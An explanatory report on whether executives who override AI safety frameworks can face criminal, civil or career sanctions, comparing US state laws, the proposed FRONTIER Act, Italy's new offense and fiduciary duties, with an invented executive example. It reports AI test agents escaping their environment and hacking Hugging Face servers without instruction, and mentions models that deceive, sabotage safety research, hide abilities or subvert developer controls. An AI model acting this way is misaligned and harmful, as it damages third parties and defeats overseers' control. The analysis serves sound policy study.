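# Criminal sanctions for executives who breach AI safety commitments

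## What does it mean for an executive to breach an AI safety commitment?

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish rules for their own conduct. The rules state which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model fails a test, which may include holding the model back. These rules began as voluntary promises, but since January 2026 a California statute has required the largest developers to follow what they publish. European Union law imposes comparable duties, and a New York statute will do the same from January 2027.

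These laws place the duty on the company, but particular people decide whether to release a model, and one of them may go ahead when the rule requires a stop. People disagree about whether that person should face prison, lose the profit or lose their career. Any answer requires first deciding what counts as a breach.

Here, a safety commitment is any promise a developer makes about safety, whether or not the law enforces it. A safety obligation is a commitment or rule that is legally binding through a statute, an order or a contract. An override occurs when someone with authority decides to go ahead even though a commitment or obligation requires stopping.

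### Frontier developers and their frameworks

The most useful definitions come from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law defines a frontier developer as a person (which legally includes a company) who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, according to the California Department of Technology. A frontier model is one that takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts later fine-tuning toward that total. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from METR, a nonprofit that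 evaluates frontier models.

A safety framework is the document in which a developer states its rules. SB 53 requires it to address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds of dangerous capability, which safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and how it reviews those safeguards before deploying the model or using it extensively in-house.

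Under a typical rule, the company will not release a model that can do a certain dangerous thing until a certain safeguard is in place. Overriding the rule usually means releasing a model that has the dangerous capability without that safeguard.

Much of what people hold against AI companies falls outside what SB 53 requires a framework to cover, including harm to users one at a time, however grave. For example, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that at least eight states were suing OpenAI by November 2026 over harm they attribute to ChatGPT's conversations with children and adults.

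### From promise to order

Safety commitments vary in how binding they are, and voluntary promises are the least binding. AI companies began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News, in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, described it as a statement of principles that voluntarily commits the companies to "robust internal controls".

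A company that abandons such a promise may lose credibility, staff or customers, but no authority can force it to keep the promise. The law applies only indirectly. A state can sue the company for deception if it keeps telling the public that it honors a promise it has dropped. The wrong is then the misleading statement, so a company that had announced its change of mind would not be liable for deception.

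The middle category is the published framework that a statute requires the company to follow. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Kodama and Chen tell laboratory staff that the commitments in a framework are legally binding and that a breach can bring a civil fine. The act separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, imposes the duty to comply in the same words.

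The company still picks its own tests, thresholds and safeguards, so the state enforces a standard that the company wrote. Two competitors could release equally dangerous models, and only the one with the more demanding framework would have broken the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the act's requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

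The EU leaves developers less freedom. Its Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lists the risks that signatories must assess and sets some minimum standards. For example, security measures must protect a model against insiders and non-state outside attackers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta has not, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. California may move in the same direction. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a group of experts to propose ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws within two months. The ideas under consideration include having independent third parties verify or write the frameworks, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

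The most binding kind of commitment is a government order, in which a court or regulator, not the company, writes the terms. The order names the company, specifies what it must do or stop doing, and stays in force until the authority that issued it, or a higher one, changes it. Florida's attorney general, for example, has asked a court for an interim order that would halt OpenAI's frontier development unless outsiders oversee it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. An order makes a large difference to individual executives because an injunction ordinarily also binds company officers who have notice of it. An officer who has read an order addressed to the company will also find it much harder to plead that the rule was only internal policy.

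### Override, failure and revision

A dangerous release or experiment can come about in three ways. A person with authority can knowingly override a rule, a company can break a rule without anyone in it deciding to, or a company can rewrite the rule and then comply fully with the new version. Whether an individual can be held to account depends almost entirely on which of these happened, even if the harm is the same.

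An override in the strict sense requires a rule, a person with the power to halt the release, and that person's awareness of the facts that make the release a breach. Each of these can remain unsettled, as a dispute over an OpenAI model shows. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. According to Nolan, the group argued that the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

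OpenAI denies the violation, disputing both what the framework requires and what the model can do. The company concedes that the framework's wording is "ambiguous", but says the extra safeguards are required only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It also says that GPT-5.3-Codex did not show such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

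The critics have a good point about timing, since a company that finds its own rule ambiguous can clarify it before release. But even if a court fully adopted their reading of the framework, that would establish that the company breached it, but not that any executive knowingly overrode it. An executive who believed that the rule did not apply knew the facts but misread the rule, and whether that mistake is an excuse depends on the degree of intent the statute requires. An executive who thought the safeguards were required only if the model had autonomy, and who relied on the experts' finding that it did not, is even further from having knowingly broken the rule.

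The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, was a failure without any known decision to break a rule. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves) running on these models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, seemingly without express instruction from any human, as Arnold and Llerena noted in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to an OpenAI technical report that Axios summarized in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). No one was physically injured.

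A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI has since conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. People did make decisions, but the published account does not describe a senior person who knew of the warnings, knew that a rule required a halt, and waived it. Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a series of offenses, but that the law cannot reach this conduct because an AI is not a legal person and the ordinary ways to convict a company depend on a human with a guilty mind.

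Arnold and Llerena conclude that even the new AI statutes arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the incident. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm of at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, but only if the episode also demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

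California's attorney general describes these events as more deliberate than OpenAI does. The state sued on November 16, 2026, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and failed to comply with its own internal policies. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and safeguards it has strengthened since July.

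The complaint applies the word "knowingly" to OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state also sues a hundred unnamed defendants, but it names no executive, and the caption cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. A company may well know that its models are dangerous in general while no single officer knows that a particular test has to stop. Alabama has come closer to singling out an executive. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) has Altman's name in its title, though a subpoena only opens an inquiry. If evidence emerges that an executive read the warnings and kept the tests running against a policy that required a halt, the incident would become a case of override.

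Penalties are least likely to apply when a company changes a commitment instead of breaking it. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material modification, to publish the new version with a justification. The provision does not require a regulator's approval or forbid a weaker version. Suppose that a model fails a required test on Monday. Releasing it on Tuesday would break the framework. But if the company deletes the test from the framework on Tuesday and releases the same model on Wednesday, it has arguably complied, and the public may wait weeks for the explanation. The act limits this somewhat, because the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new model and may not mislead anyone about them.

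The GPT-5.3-Codex release is also close to this line. OpenAI published its narrower reading of when the safeguards apply in the safety report released with the model, and presents it as a clarification of what the framework had always meant. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. If the critics are right about the original meaning, OpenAI weakened its own framework at the moment of release by reinterpreting it instead of openly amending it.

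There are good reasons to let companies revise their safety frameworks. Testing methods improve, last year's threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a developer that could never loosen a rule would have reason to write vague ones from the start. But the freedom to revise also limits what any penalty for overrides can achieve, because an executive who fears the penalty can have the framework changed first. The kind of independent verification that Newsom's experts are considering could make this harder, and a government order rules it out because the company cannot amend the order.

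### Three sanctions, two aims and an invented example

An executive who overrides a rule could face three sanctions. A criminal conviction is a public finding of guilt that can carry a prison sentence. Disgorgement is a court order to give up the profit made from a wrong, regardless of how much anyone else lost. An industry bar prohibits a person from working in an industry or holding certain posts in it.

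Criminal sanctions serve two aims. One is deterrence, which prevents conduct by making people expect to be worse off if they engage in it. The other is blame, or the expressive function of punishment, which is to declare publicly that the conduct was wrong and identify who is answerable for it.

This section uses an invented example to compare the sanctions in dollars. The figures are not estimates for any real company. Executive R decides on releases at a frontier developer worth $100 billion and owns 0.3% of the company. A new model fails a test that the company's framework requires it to pass. R knows the result and the rule but releases the model anyway.

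Early release adds 2% to the company's value, which gains shareholders $2 billion, including $6 million on R's stake. There is also a 5% chance that the model causes $100 billion in external harm, meaning harm to anyone other than the company and its shareholders. R earns $10 million a year and has 15 working years left.

The expected external harm is 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion, which is two and a half times the shareholders' gain. The release therefore loses $3 billion on average when everyone's gains and losses are counted. R is $6 million better off before any sanction, and there is a 95% chance that the harm never happens.

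## Is such a breach a crime today, and what would proposed laws change?

In the United States, Executive R does not commit a crime merely by releasing the model. R's company has broken its own framework, and California can impose a civil fine on the company for that. But California's statute sets no penalty for the person who made the decision, and neither do the New York and Illinois statutes that start to apply in January 2027. Under general criminal law, R could commit a crime by lying about the release, and perhaps by going ahead with it if people died as a result.

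Lawmakers have begun to write offenses specifically for AI. Italy has had one in its criminal code since September 30, 2026, and two proposals in the US Congress would create prison terms of 10 and 20 years. Most of these offenses would still not cover R's decision.

### Fines on the company

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a large frontier developer liable for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to comply with its own framework, publish a required document or report a critical safety incident, or if it misleads the public about its compliance. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause does not require knowledge or intent, so the state need not prove that anyone at the company decided to break the rule. This makes the company easier to fine, but it also means the same cap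 applies to a deliberate override and a clerical lapse.

New York's RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate published it, has the same $1 million cap for a first violation and a $3 million cap for each later one. These penalties fall on large frontier developers. The act's definition of a "person" includes individuals, but an executive could be penalized only if the executive were the developer and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act also sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of the developer's ownership and contacts.

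Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in early July 2026. The maximum penalties are again $1 million and $3 million, and only the attorney general can enforce them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk starts in January 2027. The duty to publish and maintain a framework starts a year later, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). An override during 2027 would therefore probably carry no penalty there unless the company also misled the public.

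California and New York both began with higher maximum penalties. SB 53's maximum was $10 million before amendments reduced it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's caps were $10 million and $30 million until the legislature brought them close to California's.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The Commission has had this power since August 2026. But the fine falls on the provider, which in practice is the company.

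In the example, these fines give R almost no reason to stop. A $1 million penalty is 0.05% of the $2 billion that shareholders gain from the early release. With a 0.3% stake, R bears $3,000 of the penalty and gains $6 million from the release. If the company's turnover were $10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million. Shareholders would still be $1.7 billion ahead and R $5.1 million ahead, before counting any damage to the company's reputation.

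### Lying about the release

Existing criminal law most easily reaches executives who make false statements or falsify records. Anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement on a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. Falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years. Both offenses apply to individuals as well as companies, and neither requires harm to anyone.

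The case of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, is the nearest precedent. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written report. In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets the terms.

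Prosecutors charged only the company, and the charge concerned its report. They had to show that Cruise knew about the dragging and left it out, not that it had put an unsafe car on the road, which would have meant arguing about software design and how safe a car must be. An AI developer would face the same kind of case if it hid a failed test from a federal investigator.

R can avoid such a charge by telling the truth. If the risk summary that SB 53 requires at deployment includes the failed test, R has concealed nothing, and the company has in effect admitted a violation punishable by at most $1 million in California. If the summary omits the test, the company commits another civil violation by breaking the rule against misleading statements. R would commit a federal false-statement offense only if the lie concerned a matter before a federal body.

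Fraud is the other possibility. Suppose R tells investors in a new funding round that the model passed every required test. If R knows this is false and investors would care about it, prosecutors could charge wire fraud or securities fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. But the charge would treat the investors as the victims, not the people exposed to the 5% chance of harm. R could endanger those people just as much while being completely frank with shareholders.

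California once considered making executives criminally liable for false safety certifications. SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, would have expanded the crime of perjury by requiring developers to certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury, with a senior officer's signature, according to a 2024 draft on LegiPlex. Perjury carries a sentence of two to four years in California. The legislature dropped the clause in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

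With the clause in force, R could still have released the model without committing a crime, as long as nobody signed a false certificate. But the requirement might have changed the decision. Before signing, someone senior would have had to ask whether the company had followed its rules, and could hardly have claimed afterward not to know.

### Endangering or killing people

A few general crimes cover the danger or the harm itself. In New York, a person who recklessly creates a substantial risk of serious physical injury to someone else commits reckless endangerment, a misdemeanor, even if no one is hurt. The offense becomes a felony, with up to seven years in prison, if the conduct creates a grave risk of death and shows depraved indifference to human life. California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters, has no general offense of this kind.

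Reckless endangerment fits R's state of mind fairly well, because R knew that the model had failed a test meant to detect danger and went ahead anyway. The offense is harder to apply to the risk R created. In an ordinary case, such as firing a gun toward a house or driving at a crowd, the people in danger are close by. R created a 5% chance of harm to unknown people, and that harm may also depend on what a criminal or an AI agent later does with the model. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that the risk was substantial, and that R consciously disregarded it and did not honestly believe the test was too strict. The case would be novel but not absurd, since a 5% chance of killing many people is worse than many risks that courts already treat as reckless.

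Involuntary manslaughter requires a death. In California it includes killing someone through criminal negligence, which is far more serious than the carelessness that supports a civil lawsuit. The sentence is two to four years. In the example, there is a 95% chance that no one dies and the charge is unavailable. Two executives who made the same decision with the same knowledge could therefore face very different outcomes, depending on luck.

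Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened an investigation of OpenAI under the state's general criminal law over ChatGPT's exchanges with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime is guilty of the crime itself, but normally only if they intended it to take place. A chatbot has no intention that the law recognizes, and an executive who releases a model knowing that some users will misuse it does not intend any particular shooting. The investigation may find that people at the company knew something more specific. Without such knowledge, aiding and abetting is a poor fit for a decision like R's, in which the executive accepts a risk and hopes that nothing happens.

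### Offenses written for AI

The leading proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes a much stricter regime. Neither is law. Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

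The table compares these proposals with Italy's new offenses, the perjury clause California dropped, and the offense Slabe proposed in 2026 after the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Offense and status | Conduct | Mental state | Who it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, article 437-bis: omission (in force) | Leaving out required safety or human-oversight measures in a high-risk AI system, creating a danger to life or safety | Intent, or gross negligence with a shorter sentence | People who design, train, produce or market the system | 5 years, or 8 if the danger is to state security |
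| Italy, article 437-bis: tampering (in force) | Altering a high-risk AI system, creating the same kinds of danger | Intent | Anyone | 6 years, or 10 if the danger is to state security |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8(m)(3) (bill) | Violating a federal emergency order, or directing, inducing or procuring a violation | Willfulness | Any person | 10 years and $1 million per violation |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposal) | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or breaking a pause on advanced AI | An attempt to violate or circumvent the rules; the sponsors' summary specifies nothing more | Any person or entity | 20 years for a person, a "corporate death penalty" for an entity |
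| "Failure to prevent" (Slabe's proposal) | Failing to prevent harm by the company's AI | No guilty mind in any human | Companies | British offenses of this type carry an unlimited fine |
| SB 1047 perjury clause (dropped in 2024) | Falsely certifying compliance | Knowledge that the statement is false | The person who signs | 4 years |

### Fines for the framework, prison for the order

The FRONTIER Act would keep the state laws' basic duty to publish and follow a framework, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for its contents. The federal rules would displace much of the state legislation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws affected. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so a state prosecutor could still charge someone with reckless endangerment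 or manslaughter.

The bill sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking a framework and counts each day as a separate violation. Daily penalties could far exceed a single $1 million fine, but they fall on a "frontier developer", which the bill defines as an entity, so R would owe nothing personally. If the violation lasted a full year, R's company would pay up to $365 million, which would reduce the value of R's stake by about $1.1 million. At that rate, the fines would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to equal the $2 billion that the company's shareholders gained.

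Prison would be a possible penalty only for defying an emergency order. The secretary of commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model if the secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. This order would last at most 45 days, and the company could request an expedited hearing at which the secretary would have to justify it. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and extending it would require a new finding.

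Such an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows of the order and takes part with them in the forbidden activity, which could include an executive. Anyone bound by the order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, without proof of willfulness. One day at the maximum would exceed R's whole gain from the release. A person who willfully violates the order, or willfully directs others to violate it, could also go to prison for up to 10 years and pay a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. Covering those who direct a violation matters because senior executives rarely carry one out themselves.

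R's original decision would still not be an offense under the bill. R released the model after it failed a test the company had set for itself, but no order existed then. The government might not even have known about the test. The bill requires a developer to publish its risk assessment results by the time of deployment, so R could lawfully wait until the day of release to disclose the failure.

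Outside verifiers might report the danger earlier. The bill would require a "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years, to hire a licensed verification organization with continuing access to its records. The organization would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. R's release might well fail that standard, since its expected harm exceeds the shareholders' gain, though benefits to users would also count. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. But the bill sets no penalty for releasing a model that the verifier considers inadequate. This part of the bill penalizes developers only for failing to hire a verifier, obstructing its access, failing to respond to its reports or misleading the government about the response.

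The criminal clause would therefore apply to R's later decision about whether to obey the secretary's order. Suppose the secretary learns of the failed test a week after release and orders the company to take the model offline. If R understands the order and tells the staff to leave the model running, R commits a federal crime. If R complies, there is no crime, even if the model did great damage during that week. If R had released the model's weights, the numerical parameters that allow anyone to run it, the order could stop the company from distributing them further but could not recall copies others already had.

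There is a good case for imprisoning executives who defy a government order but not those who breach their company's own framework. An order specifies exactly what executives must not do, and a government official has already decided that the danger is real. Frameworks are often vague, and because each company writes its own, the threat of prison for breaching one would be greatest for executives at the companies with the strictest rules. The drawback is that executives who act before the government issues an order risk only a fine on the company.

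Courts already have a similar power. If California or Florida won an injunction against OpenAI, an officer who knew of it and deliberately disobeyed it could be punished for contempt. In California, willful disobedience of a court order is a misdemeanor that normally carries at most six months in jail. The FRONTIER Act would increase the penalty and let an official act before a lawsuit was resolved.

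But the bill would narrow federal power in one respect. It would make the emergency order the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export-control law, for example, to impose such a restriction. Willful violations of that law carry up to 20 years in prison, so the maximum sentence for defying such a restriction could fall from 20 years to 10.

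Under the bill, developers would also send the Commerce Department reports on incidents and internal risks. An executive who knowingly and willfully lied in one could face up to five years in prison under the existing law against false statements to federal agencies, although the bill itself provides only civil penalties for such lies. For R, this criminal liability could matter more in practice than the emergency-order clause, because the reports would be routine and emergency orders would presumably be rare.

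### A ban on superintelligence

A proposal from Sanders and Casar would instead forbid anyone to develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence". The term includes systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of advanced AI would have to pause until a new federal agency had set up clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

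A person who attempted to violate or circumvent these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. An entity would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Of the American proposals, this one would probably apply to R most directly. If the pause was in force and R's model counted as advanced AI, the release would very likely violate the pause. But the failed test would be irrelevant to R's guilt, because releasing a model that had passed every test would be just as illegal. The proposal would replace the company's judgment with a government prohibition, so it does not answer what an executive should face for overriding a safety rule while development remains lawful. Once the agency issued its rules and development resumed, the answer would depend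 on what those rules required of each release.

### Italy's crime of leaving out safeguards

Italy's offense comes closer to R's actual conduct, because it punishes a failure to adopt safeguards. In a law that took effect on October 10, 2025, Parliament gave the government 12 months to write such offenses, both intentional and negligent. Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026) explains that they were to cover failures to adopt safety measures when the failure creates a concrete danger to life, public safety or the security of the state. The cabinet gave its final approval on August 4, 2026, according to Rinaldini (2026), and Legislative Decree 160 of September 9 came into force on September 30.

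The decree added article 437-bis to the criminal code. Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) summarizes the final text, which has four parts. Anyone who intentionally omits human oversight, or the technical safety measures required for designing, training, producing or marketing a high-risk system, faces one to five years in prison if the omission endangers life or safety. If the omission is grossly negligent, the sentence is a sixth to a third shorter, according to Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* (2026). Tampering with a system carries two to six years. The article also covers professional users, such as a bank that runs a high-risk system, but only if they intentionally fail to supervise it.

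That last limit was added late. The June draft covered professional users and developers in the same clause and made both punishable for gross negligence, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI* reported at the time. The draft also set a sentence of three to 10 years for tampering. The final text reserves that sentence for tampering that endangers state security.

Prosecutors can act before an accident happens. Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that monitors traffic and controls the traffic lights. If its maker leaves out a required safeguard and this endangers drivers, the maker can be guilty even if no cars collide. But Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* stresses that the court needs rigorous proof that the omission actually endangered someone's life or safety, and that a malfunction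 or missing paperwork is not enough.

Suppose that R's release falls under Italian jurisdiction. R knowingly left out a safeguard, as the article requires, but the other conditions are harder to meet. The offense covers only systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, mostly because of their use in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, hiring or the courts. The act regulates general-purpose models under separate rules, even when they pose large-scale risks, so a frontier model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. If another company built R's model into a traffic-control system, that company, rather than R, would ordinarily be responsible for the system's safeguards.

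The missing safeguard must also be one that the law requires. R broke the company's framework, but a test that appears only in that framework would not count unless it matched a legal duty. Finally, a 5% chance of future harm may not be the concrete danger the article requires, and purely financial harm does not endanger life or safety. Italy's law would therefore probably not cover R's decision either, although it would cover an executive who knowingly sold an unsafe medical or traffic system in the same way.

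The company can also be liable if its managers or staff commit the offense in its interest or to its advantage. According to Studio Cataldi, such an advantage includes getting a product to market faster without the necessary precautions, which is what R's shareholders gained. The sanctions include fines, the loss of licenses and a ban on government contracts. Domani notes, however, that they do not include the most severe measure in Italy's system of corporate liability, a ban on operating the business.

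Some in the industry object that the offense exposes executives and compliance officers to criminal liability before the technical standards under the AI Act are complete, according to Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal*. The rules were still changing, since the European Union's *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July, less than three months before the Italian offense took effect. Decode39 also cites the conviction of Mauro Moretti, the former head of Italy's state railways, over the 2009 Viareggio rail disaster as a sign that Italian courts are willing to hold senior managers personally responsible for safety failures.

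### Convicting the company or the person

Slabe's "failure to prevent" offense is meant for cases where no human had a guilty mind, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Britain introduced this kind of offense for bribery in 2010 and later extended it to tax evasion and fraud. In the British version, a company is guilty if someone acting for it commits the underlying crime, unless it can show that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent the crime. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a director knew about it.

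Such an offense could well apply to R's company if the 5% chance of harm came true. The company would find it very hard to argue that its procedures were reasonable if an executive had released a model after a failed test. The offense would also give companies a reason to build procedures that an impatient executive could not easily bypass. But the company would be convicted, not R. R would lose money only through the fall in the value of R's shares, and if the harm never occurred, there would be nothing to prosecute.

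Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has called for executives to be personally liable. Under some older US laws, mainly on food and drugs, courts can already convict a responsible manager without proof that the manager knew of the violation. A legislature would not need to go that far to cover R's conduct, because R knew both the rule and the test result. It could create an offense for officers who knowingly authorize a release that breaches a framework the law requires the company to follow.

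SB 53 already requires a company to follow its framework, and the criminal clause of the FRONTIER Act covers a person who directs others to commit a violation. A legislature that combined the two to create such an offense would also have to limit the company's freedom to amend its framework, for example by making the most important tests a federal minimum that no company could remove.

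## Why do directors' and officers' duties to the company fail when outsiders bear the harm?

Directors and officers owe a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and some who enriched themselves at the company's expense have spent years in prison. This duty is no substitute for a new offense in R's case, because R's release makes the shareholders richer on average and the people R put in danger have no claim under these rules.

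Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, makes one important exception. Its judges treat an executive who knowingly breaks the law for profit as disloyal, even if the company gains. That rule probably covers R, because SB 53 requires R's company to follow its framework. But the damages R would owe depend on what the company lost, which could be as little as a $1 million fine.

### Who owes what to whom

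A fiduciary must manage someone else's affairs for that person's benefit. Directors are fiduciaries because they control the money shareholders put in. Officers, including R, are the executives who run the company from day to day, and they owe the same basic duties.

The duty of care requires directors and officers to inform themselves and think before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. The best-known American example of the duty of loyalty is *Meinhard v. Salmon*, which *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) retells. Meinhard and Salmon had jointly leased and developed a property in New York. As the lease was ending, the landlord offered Salmon a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon should have disclosed the offer and let Meinhard share in it.

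Courts enforce the duty of loyalty much more strictly than the duty of care. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal stake, however badly it turned out. The rule lets directors take business risks without risking their own wealth, as Vice Chancellor Strine (2011) explained in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*. Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence, but not for disloyalty or knowing violations of the law.

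When a director or officer breaches a duty to the company, the claim for damages belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether to sue, but the wrongdoers may sit on it. A derivative suit lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf. Chancellor McCormick, who heads Delaware's Court of Chancery, set out the conditions in *Brewer v. Turner* (McCormick, 2025). The shareholder must show that the board wrongly refused to sue, or that at least half the directors could not decide impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Any damages go to the company. Someone who owns no shares cannot bring such a suit, even if the breach harmed them badly.

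### The analogy with betraying investors

There is a serious argument for treating a safety commitment like investors' money. Investors rely on managers whose work they mostly cannot check. Similarly, the public cannot run a frontier developer's safety tests and depends on the company to act on the results. An executive who waives a failed test for profit resembles a trustee who gambles with a trust fund, except that the public could lose lives as well as money.

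OpenAI's charter also says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. Latsonas doubts that a duty so broad can bind anyone, and points out that its supposed beneficiaries could not enforce it.

Courts can punish executives harshly for betraying shareholders. In 2005, a New York judge sentenced Dennis Kozlowski, the former chief executive of Tyco, to 8⅓ to 25 years in prison for stealing from the company, largely through bonuses its board had not approved. It seems perverse to punish such theft more severely than a decision that could kill thousands of people.

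But Kozlowski went to prison for larceny and related crimes. A breach of fiduciary duty is not in itself a crime in the United States, and an honest manager who makes a disastrous decision usually pays nothing. The executives who receive long sentences are those who take money from the company or lie to its investors. R did neither, and the release added $2 billion to the company's value.

### R's shareholders have no loss to sue for

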